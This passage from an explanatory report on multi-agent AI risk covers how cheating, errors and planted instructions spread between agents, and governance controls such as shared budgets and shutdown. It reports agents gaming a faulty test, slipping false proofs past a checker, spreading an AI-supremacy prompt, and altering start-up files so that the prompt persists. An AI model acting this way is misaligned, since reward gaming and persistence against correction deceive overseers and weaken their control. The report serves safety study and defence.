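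The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours, because all the agents in a network worked on the same problem and some problems lead to more cheating than others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The planted cheat also can't explain all the cheating on the first problem. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so the 11% that cheated is about 21 agents. Only six agents could see the planted cheater, so at least 15 must have started cheating without copying it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Seeing honest teammates fail can apparently lead some agents to cheat, and other agents then copy them.

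Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof in a library that other agents consulted for good technique. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems by then, and got false proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

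Incidents like this make it hard to tell whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses one in which agents shared exploits on a message board. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If agents inclined to cheat tend to find each other, cheating will seem to spread even when no agent's behaviour has changed. The experiments with planted records avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

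### Errors passed on as facts

Copied cheating is one of several ways for agents to fail together. Reid and colleagues, whose August 2026 report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, define a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. They sort its failures into four groups:

- miscoordination, in which one agent misreads what another meant;
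- propagation, in which an error, a false belief or a malicious instruction travels from agent to agent;
- strategic failures, in which agents with competing goals harm each other or outsiders;
- environment failures, in which many agents act on the same market or system and destabilise it.

Agents can miscoordinate even when none of them is faulty. Suppose the online retailer from earlier sections adds a chat agent that talks to customers and passes their requests to the refund agent. The chat agent writes "refund approved", meaning that the customer is eligible. The refund agent takes this to mean that staff have approved the refund, and pays $2,000. Each agent could still pass every test of its own job. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead of free text for such handoffs, but warn that two organisations can still interpret a field called "authorised" differently.

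As a mistake spreads among agents, they can come to accept it as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

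A cascade occurs when one agent's failure causes failures in other agents that depend on it or copy it. Later agents often fail to stop a cascade. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan, and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

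Adding agents doesn't automatically protect against mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that when agents divide up a task, they produce no duplicate work that could reveal their mistakes. If ten agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and all ten parts are needed, the result will be right only about 60% of the time.

### Team structure and checking

Whether agents check each other depends on how their team is organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks ranging from financial analysis to software engineering. Each arrangement had the same tools and roughly the same total computation.

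| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | Separately, and software joins their answers | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | By debating with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct contact | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their work | 4.4 | 53.7% |

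The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work their coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. They failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the other teams failed about as many as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The members of an independent team can't infect each other, because they never communicate. Their errors reach the final answer because nobody compares their work.

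Teams whose agents compared their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where figures are easy to verify. This is good evidence that checking between agents helps. A team may still do worse overall, though, because its messages use computation that the agents could have used for the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, but every kind of team did at least 39% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

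The evidence on central coordinators conflicts. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled the spread of a planted error like that of a disease, and found that it spread faster in a team with a central hub (a fitted rate of 0.67) than in a decentralised one (0.37), though it eventually reached all of the first team and 98% of the second. Earlier studies summarised in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* found that teams with hierarchical oversight withstood faulty agents better than teams that held open discussions. Both findings can be right, because a coordinator that checks messages can stop an error, while one that only forwards them delivers it to everyone. The earlier studies also found that moderately sparse links between agents worked best, because they limited errors but still let useful information through.

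Some measurements of how failures spread are unreliable. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together and the researchers gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When other agents reported the mistake, an automated judge counted their reports as hallucinations. An agent that had noticed the error could therefore appear to have adopted it.

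### Instructions that travel between agents

An attacker can plant an instruction that also tells each agent to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and prompted one to spread an idea. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. Another AI model rewrote the prompts over several generations and kept those that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file.

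Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents that adopted the idea sometimes abandoned their coding and altered start-up files so that it would persist. In one of 20 trials, they even sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on.

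Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested chains of up to ten meetings in which agents lost their working memory between sessions, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. Some prompts lasted the whole chain with their message mostly intact, while others kept spreading but changed in content. For example, a claim that AI depends on American technology became a remark about the software the agents were running on.

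A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues' results fit their conclusion that the danger is real but limited for now. However, attackers made 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to a count cited by Reid and colleagues. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked.

A malicious request can do damage without spreading far if it reaches an agent with more authority. The retailer's chat agent can't pay refunds, but it can send requests to an agent that can. A fraudster who deceives the chat agent may therefore get a payment, even though each agent's permissions look correct on their own. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues suggest checking at each sensitive action whether the original request was authorised, instead of trusting the agent that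 passed it on.

### Collusion and harmful competition

Agents can also cause harm when each does its job well. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10, to 100 customers a day who always choose the cheaper shop. If both charge $15, each sells 50 and makes $250 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $14 sells all 100 and makes $400. If the other shop matches the cut the next day, each makes only $200 a day from then on, and the first shop's $150 gain is gone after three days. If the other shop's pricing agent matches the cut within minutes, the first shop gains almost nothing. Two agents that learn from such results can both keep the price at $15 without exchanging a message.

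Reid and colleagues call this tacit collusion, as opposed to collusion through open or hidden messages. They cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but agents built on language models have also arrived at inflated prices in simulations. Testing one pricing agent would reveal nothing wrong, since it was supposed to maximise profit. The deployer also has little reason to look for the problem, because its customers pay the higher prices.

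Competition can be as harmful as collusion. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Reid and colleagues describe, groups of language models shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The same could happen inside a company whose agents share a daily allowance for a paid service. Each agent would have reason to use as much as its task required, and all of them would stop working when the allowance ran out.

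The evidence for these failures is weaker than the evidence for copied cheating. It comes mostly from simulations and from older algorithms in markets where prices are public and change often.

### Identical flaws in copies of one model

In a correlated failure, many agents go wrong at once, without any contact, because they share a model, prompt, tool or data source. For example, if a chain of 1,000 shops uses the same refund agent, and a certain phrase in a customer's message makes it skip a check, the phrase will work in every shop. A thousand human clerks would be unlikely to share exactly the same weakness.

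Buying agents from different suppliers only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of one model would presumably agree even more often. A vote among such agents can therefore produce a majority for a wrong answer. Discussion before the vote can make this worse, because models tend to move towards the apparent consensus. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

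Mixing models is still worthwhile if they differ in the relevant weakness. The false contact list spread in AI Village even though the agents came from several companies. But in the cheating experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied what GPT-5.6 Luna almost always copied.

### The arithmetic of spread

A simple branching model shows why small differences between agents can matter so much. Suppose each failing agent reaches five others, and each of those adopts the failure with probability *q*. One failure then causes 5*q* new ones on average, each of those causes 5*q* more, and so on. If 5*q* is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

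1 + 5q + (5q)² + … = 1 / (1 − 5q)

| Chance of adoption (*q*) | New failures per failing agent | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | Limited only by the number of agents |

Above 0.2, a failure can keep spreading until it runs out of agents. It may still die out by chance if the first few agents it reaches all ignore it. At *q* = 0.25, a single failure has about a 45% chance of spreading widely. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a general form of this rule, in which an idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting.

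An update that made every agent slightly more trusting could raise *q* from 0.10 to 0.18. The expected total number of failures would rise from two to ten, yet a test of one agent could easily miss the change. If the deployer ran 100 trials before the update and 100 after, the difference would fall short of statistical significance more often than not.

By the same calculation, if checks between agents cut *q* by 22.7%, the average reduction in factual errors that Kim and colleagues found, a group with *q* = 0.22 would drop to 0.17. A failure that could have grown without limit would then have an expected total of about seven. This is only an illustration, since factual errors and adopted failures differ, but it shows that a check can be valuable even if it misses most errors.

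Some of the cheating results can be used directly as values of *q* in the model. With six neighbours, the critical value is 1/6, or about 17%. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 76% cheated without a warning, far above the critical value, and 2.5% cheated with two warnings, far below it. With one warning, 12 of 80 agents (15%) cheated. That is just below the critical value, but 80 agents are too few to be sure, because the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 24%. The most extra evidence is needed near the critical value, where a mistake also does the most harm.

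*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents in a team respond to several kinds of bad input, then combines the results along the team's workflow to predict how susceptible the whole team is.

The branching model makes two assumptions that often fail. It assumes that a failure always reaches new agents, but in a small team the same agents soon receive the error again, so the real total is lower. It also assumes that agents adopt a failure independently of each other, which may not be true of copies of one model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and one error in ten exploits a weakness they all share, while the other nine affect only the agent that made them. The average *q* is still 0.1, so the formula predicts a total of two. The true average is about 100, because one error in ten affects all 1,000 agents.

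Differences between models reduce the spread of failures. If *q* is 0.3, each failure causes 1.5 more on average, and the number of failures can keep growing. If half the agents use a model that never adopts the failure, the average falls to 0.75 and the expected total is four failures.

### How common connected agents are

These calculations matter only where agents interact. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Many had several agents, but each worked on its own. In systems with several stages, one agent typically passed the whole request to a specialist and stopped, so there was little back-and-forth in which an error could grow.

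The main exception was coding, where commercial agents already launch other agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Vaid, by contrast, describes coordinating agents as pervasive in areas from scientific research to finance. The two accounts may differ partly because they cover different fields. The cheating experiments apply most directly to coding. The consultation covered only a selection of companies, including marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, so it can't give a percentage. Practice may also have changed since.

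An organisation can also end up with a multi-agent system that it never designed. Staff members' assistants may edit the same documents or calendars, and one assistant may then rely on another's mistake. Customers have also begun to send their own agents to deal with companies. If some refund requests come from customers' agents, a retailer's refund agent is interacting with agents that the retailer has never tested and can't switch off, even if the retailer thinks its agent works alone.

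## Setting thresholds for a deployment of many agents

Suppose a chain of fifty shops runs a refund agent in each shop. Each agent may pay out at most $2,000 a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of losing the full amount to error or fraud. A manager who assesses one agent finds an expected loss of $2 a day, which seems too small to need attention.

The risk of the fleet depends on whether the agents fail separately or together. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails on a given day is 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and the loss on such a day is nearly always $2,000. If every failure comes from a single flaw that all fifty agents share, the chance is 0.1%, but the loss is $100,000.

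| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss in a day | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Usual size of a loss | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $100 | $100 |
| Chance of losing over $10,000 in a day | About 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a $100,000 day within a year | Practically zero | 31% |

A limit on the chance of a large loss distinguishes these fleets, which a threshold on expected loss cannot do. If the chain requires the chance of losing more than $10,000 in a day to stay below one in 10,000, the independent fleet passes easily and the other fails.

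In most real fleets, some failures affect one agent and others affect all of them. To keep the chance of a $100,000 day below 1% a year, shared causes would have to account for no more than about 2.8% of each agent's failures. Testing agents individually can't establish that share, because even if the chain knew all fifty failure rates exactly, the chance of all fifty agents failing on the same day could be anywhere from zero to 0.1%.

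### Measuring shared failures

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored both. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, one failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. In fact, both failed on 36.3%, which was 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

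Some of that overlap could be because the second agent received faulty work from the first. But in a version where the agents never saw each other's output, two copies still both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

The fifty refund agents deal with different customers, so their everyday mistakes should overlap much less than this. But a fraudster's trick could work on all of them. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the fleet, but it is a reason not to assume 2.8% without evidence.

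A company that doesn't know how much its agents' failures overlap can still calculate the worst case. Suppose a job needs all four of its agents to succeed, and each succeeds 75% of the time. If their failures were independent, the job would succeed 32% of the time. In the worst case, exactly one agent fails on every attempt, so the guaranteed minimum success rate for the job is zero.

Measuring joint results raises that minimum. Four copies of one model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee joint success on only 24.6% of the tasks using the success rates of single agents and pairs, and on 41.2% after adding the rates for groups of three. Fitting a standard statistical model of correlation is a common shortcut, but it can be badly wrong. In a case built to mislead such a model, its 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only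 1% with 2,000. Accuracy fell because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

### Inheriting the highest tier

Few organisations have the data for such calculations, and existing rules for combining risk offer little help. Revised American guidance for banks puts more emphasis on aggregate risk, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, but the guidance excludes agentic AI. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory guidance on model risk management* also sets no enforceable standards.

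*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* assigns a multi-agent system the highest risk tier among its agents, because a risky agent's effects can spread to the others. This rule works for a chat agent that passes requests to a refund agent, since anyone who deceives the chat agent may get money out of the refund agent.

But a maximum doesn't grow with the number of agents. If fifty agents each score 1 on all twelve dimensions, the group is in the lowest tier however they are connected, unless an assessor raises a rating because of the connections. For example, the rubric gives an agent in a chained workflow "with potential domino effects" a 2 for temporal coupling, and one that orchestrates a fleet a 3 for control over other agents. Adding one orchestrator would move the whole group from the lowest tier to the highest. If the same fifty agents coordinated through a shared file instead,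 an assessor who rated each agent separately could easily leave them all in the lowest tier.

The rule also gives the same result for the two refund fleets, because the agents have the same ratings in both. A simple fix is to rate the fleet a second time as if it were one agent. Its blast radius would then be the whole company, which scores 3.

For large and varied groups, the rule has the opposite fault, because it can put too many agents in the highest tier. If a company drew three agents at random from the seven typical ones that TrustX describes, at least one would be in the highest tier 92% of the time. If every assistant in a company can edit the same calendar and one of them is in the highest tier, the rule puts them all there. The threshold then no longer helps the company decide which agents to review first. TrustX leaves a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work.

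### Blocking agents that depend on a failure

*Recursive Governance* sets a rule that blocks any agent that depends on a failed one, instead of giving the group its own tier. The institution draws a graph with an arrow from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. If an agent fails its behavioural test, the rule blocks every agent downstream of it, directly or indirectly, even those that passed their own tests.

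The paper proves that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of a failure. An agent downstream of a failure is blocked by definition. Conversely, every blocked agent has a failed or blocked agent upstream. If that upstream agent is blocked, it also has a failed or blocked agent upstream, and so on. The graph is finite and has no loops, so this chain must end, and it can end only at an agent that failed.

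In the paper's simulation of a bank with 17 agents linked by 15 arrows, the agent that executes trades fails. The rule blocks six other agents and leaves ten running. Two of the six use the failed agent's output directly, and the other four are further downstream. One of the six, which sends alerts when trading limits are breached, also draws on a healthy agent, but the rule still blocks it because a single path from a failed agent is enough.

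An agent's own tier does not affect this. The scheme adds penalties to an agent's risk score only to show how deep in the cascade it is, with 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. A harmless agent that formats reports goes from 4.8 to 29.8. Blocking every agent above a fixed total could shut down the riskiest agents even when nothing upstream had failed.

The proof guarantees which agents the rule blocks, so the simulation mostly checks the code. The simulation also assumes that damage follows the arrows. To test the drift monitor, it altered the reasoning of only the failed agent and the six agents the rule blocked. Nobody has tested whether real errors spread this way.

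Blocking also has drawbacks. The six blocked agents include the ones that send limit alerts and monitor trading positions, so the bank would lose two safety checks just after a failure and would need people ready to take over. Long chains would also stop often. An agent with 20 others upstream would be blocked on 18% of days if each of those failed its test on 1% of days and the failures were independent.

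The rule has several other limits:

- **Undeclared links.** The arrows come from the agents' configuration files. Two assistants that edit the same document have no arrow between them unless someone declares one. The false contact list in AI Village spread through a shared file system, which such a graph could easily omit.
- **Shared flaws.** The fifty refund agents don't use each other's output, so if one fails, the other 49 keep running with the same flaw. The chain could fix this by adding the shared prompt and model to the graph, with an arrow to every agent that uses them.
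- **Loops.** Two agents that exchange messages depend on each other, which breaks the proof. The paper's remedy is to treat each round of a loop as a separate copy of the agent, up to a fixed number of rounds. Ten agents with 20 rounds become 200 nodes. The proof works again, but in a group where everyone depends on everyone else, one failure soon blocks them all.
- **Harm without a failed test.** Two pricing agents that settle on a high price can both pass. *Recursive Governance* criticises existing bank practice for missing harm of this kind, but its own rule needs a failed test or a drift alarm before it blocks anything. *TrinityGuard* (2026) gives another example, in which several agents together reach files or networks that none could reach alone.

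Even before anything fails, the graph shows how many agents depend on each one. In the simulated bank, the trade agent has six dependants. The monitor of trading positions, in the middle tier, has three, as many as the capital reporter in the highest tier. A deployer could therefore set a threshold on the number of dependants and give any agent above it the tests for the next tier up.

### Autonomy certificates

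Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. If the agent passed the body's private tests, it would get a certificate that other developers and agents could read.

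The certificate is meant partly to help developers assemble teams of agents. A team of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because each would wait for instructions. A team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it. Feng and colleagues expect mixed teams, or teams with many level 2 agents, to be more useful, but they report no experiments on this.

Certificates could lead people to overestimate human control, because the "user" in this scheme may be another agent. A level 4 refund agent must get approval for consequential actions, but the approver could be a supervising agent that gets its own approval from a third agent. Every certificate would be accurate even though no human approved anything. A certificate for a team of agents should therefore list the points where a person decides.

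All fifty refund agents would get the same certificate whether their failures were independent or shared. Certificates would help more if they listed each agent's model and prompt, since an insurer could then see that the fifty agents were copies.

Keeping certificates current could take a lot of work. Each certificate covers an agent in a particular environment and must be renewed if either changes. Adding one agent that communicates with fifty others changes the environment of all fifty, so one such change a month would require about 600 renewals a year. Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker procedure for minor changes, and compare their scheme to the certificates that Cloudflare issues to websites. But software can check a website's configuration in seconds, while checking how an agent interacts with its users takes a series of trials.

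### Who is able to act

The proposals so far work best when someone can inspect every agent. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by whether this is possible. The tiers rank how much governance the agents share, not how much harm the agents could do.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act | What a deployer can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's internal help-desk agents | The organisation can test, limit and stop all of them | Control changes its supplier makes to the model |
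| Several organisations under agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each controls its own agents, and the marketplace controls what passes between them | Inspect or stop another seller's agent |
| Nobody | A purchasing agent that deals with unknown agents online | Each controls its own agents, and volunteers can build shared tools | Enforce any rule on the other side |

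A deployment can change category without any action by the deployer, for example when a customer's agent asks for a refund. The second category applies if the customer has agreed to the chain's terms and can be relied on to keep them, and the third applies otherwise. The deployer should therefore set a threshold that triggers a new assessment as soon as outside agents can reach the system.

In the second category, whoever runs the shared framework holds many of the controls. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before it committed. Once the deal is done, the buyer depends on the marketplace's dispute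 process. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel, but only the marketplace can impose one on every seller.

Reid and colleagues see two ways for a deployer to operate when nobody is in charge. It can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, or it can let a general-purpose agent interact with other agents that follow voluntary standards, for example by looking up their identity and reputation in a public registry. Those registries are immature, and one party can register many identities that vouch for each other.

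Agents are also poor at spotting a hostile counterpart. In a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find hidden traitors, agents playing the traitors won 70% of games. The game is roughly balanced when competent humans play it. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker. Because one attacker can pose as many agents, the deployer also needs to limit the total its agent can pay to all unknown parties.

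### Which agents count as one system

A deployer has to decide which agents belong to a group before setting a threshold for it. Reid and colleagues say this is difficult even inside one organisation, because agents and the links between them keep changing. A practical test is to ask which agents a single event could harm together.

Which agents to group together depends on the event. For a cascade, a group consists of agents that read each other's work or send each other requests. The refund agents do neither, so each is its own group. For a shared flaw, a group consists of agents with the same model, prompt or tool, so all fifty refund agents form one group. An agent can be in several groups, and each group needs its own limit.

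*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can also fail together if they rely on the same corrupted data or the same tool. If three agents from three vendors approve a refund based on the same wrong payment record, their approvals amount to one check.

The simplest group threshold is a limit on the total that the agents in the group could lose at once. For the refund fleet, that total is 50 × $2,000, or $100,000. Calculating it requires no probabilities, and it grows with each new agent. The chain could require a senior manager's approval whenever the total for agents that share a prompt exceeds, say, $50,000.

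The main drawback is having to keep a register of what each agent shares with others. The groups could also be too broad. Most companies use only a few models, so a rule that groups agents by model could put all of a company's agents in one group. A minimum amount below which agents don't count towards the total would exclude those that only answer questions.

### Shared budgets and rate limits

A cap on the group's total payouts limits the loss even if nobody knows how closely the agents' failures are linked. The cap can also be much lower than the sum of the agents' individual limits. Suppose each of 50 refund agents pays out $800 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $400. A limit of $2,000 per agent leaves room for busy days. If the shops' busy days are unrelated, the group averages $40,000 a day with a standard deviation of only about $2,800. A group cap of $50,000 would then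 block legitimate refunds on about one day in 5,000, but would halve the largest possible daily loss from $100,000 to $50,000.

The calculation fails when all the shops are busy at once, for instance after a product recall. The chain would then have to raise the cap by hand or make customers wait.

The individual limits should stay in place too. They prevent a faulty agent from using more than 4% of the budget. Without them, it could use the whole budget and stop the other 49 agents.

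Reid and colleagues recommend responding in stages, first slowing the agents down and then pausing them, and keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't stay just below them. But an attacker who can't steal money may still be able to trigger an automatic pause and stop every legitimate refund.

### Mixing models

Using several models reduces the size of a shared failure but not the expected loss. If half the refund agents ran on a second model with a separate flaw, the chain would have a 0.2% daily chance of losing $50,000 instead of a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $100 a day either way. To keep any one flaw from costing more than $10,000, the chain would need ten models with unrelated flaws, each with its own tests and updates. A budget cap is a much cheaper way to get a similar result.

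Flaws in different models are often related, too. In the experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, replacing the second agent's model weakened the link between the two agents' failures, but choosing the new model from a different vendor did not reliably weaken it further.

| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both agents failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first agent's | 37.2% | 36.3% |
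| Weaker model, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% |
| Different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% |

The weaker model from the same vendor failed so often that joint failures rose, even though the link between the agents was weaker. A better first agent helped far more. In a smaller run through another provider, Grok 4.5 did the first step and failed 1.7% of tasks. The second agent, the original Mistral model, failed only 5.9%, presumably because it received better work.

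Other research finds that mixing models has limited benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate diversity, and recommends comparing how the models behave. A deployer can do this by running the candidates on its own past cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones. Mixing is most worthwhile where one agent checks another.

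### Delegation and shutdown

A group can also grow if agents can start other agents. Suppose an agent with authority to pay $500 can start five helpers, and each helper can start five more, for three generations of helpers. That makes 156 agents, including the first. If each inherits the full $500, together they can pay out $78,000.

Reid and colleagues recommend that authority shrink at each step, so that a helper gets only what its task requires. If agents also have to divide their budget among their helpers, all 156 agents together can still pay only $500. But a helper with too little authority will stall and need a person's help. A cap on the number of agents running at once is cruder but easier to enforce.

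Stopping such a group is harder than stopping one agent, because helpers can keep working after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues want the shutdown signal to pass from each agent to its helpers. A crashed or compromised agent may never pass the signal on, so helpers also need a time limit after which they stop unless someone renews it. The safest arrangement is for the platform to keep its own list of running agents and withdraw their credentials directly.

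Short time limits interrupt legitimate long tasks, and a sudden stop can leave work half done. If a refund has gone out but the order record still lists it as due, the next agent may pay it again. The software therefore needs to record each step so a restarted agent can tell what has already happened. A deployer should also practise the shutdown with helper agents running, since a drill with one agent won't test whether the helpers stop.

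None of these controls work on another organisation's agents. A marketplace can suspend an agent from its own platform, but on the open internet nobody has the authority to shut down agents across organisations.

### Tests of the whole group

A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing the complete system in a sandbox. They would start with a few agents and a small set of actions, then add more as confidence grows. Testers should also deliberately cause failures, for example by removing a helper or giving the agents contradictory tool results.

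Waiting for failures to occur naturally would take too long. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fleet-wide failure is below 0.1% a day, the chain would need about 3,000 simulated days without such a failure. With fifty agents, that is 150,000 agent-days. The result would be valid only if the simulated customers behaved like real ones.

Planting a failure takes much less effort. The testers can give one agent a malicious instruction or a false record and count how many others act on it. The chain might require that such a failure reach more than five agents in fewer than 5% of trials. If the failure reaches no more than five agents in all of 59 trials, the chain can be 95% confident that the requirement holds. The test covers only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to plant, and the chain has to repeat it when the group of agents changes.

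A deployer can't run this test on agents that belong to others. It can build stand-ins for them, but it has to guess how the real agents work. A marketplace could require sellers to enter their agents in joint tests and share the results. Reid and colleagues describe methods for such tests as an active area of research.

### Risks outside any one organisation's control

Some group failures involve so many organisations that none of them can see the whole failure. If thousands of shopping agents follow the same price signal, they could all switch to one insurer at once when it cuts its price slightly. That insurer might then raise its price, and the agents would all move to the next one. Each agent would be doing its job, and each company's logs would look normal.

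Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. Reid and colleagues suggest similar pauses for markets with many agents, along with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. Only a market's operator or regulator can impose these measures. A single seller that slowed its own agents would lose business to competitors and do little to calm the market.

A deployer can't find out how many of the outside agents it deals with run on the same model as its own unless a contract or a law requires disclosure. Companies also have little reason to publish their near misses, although those records would help everyone estimate how often agents fail together. Without such data, a deployer can't safely assume that outside agents will fail independently of its own, so it should set its agents' combined budget at an amount it could afford to lose in one day.
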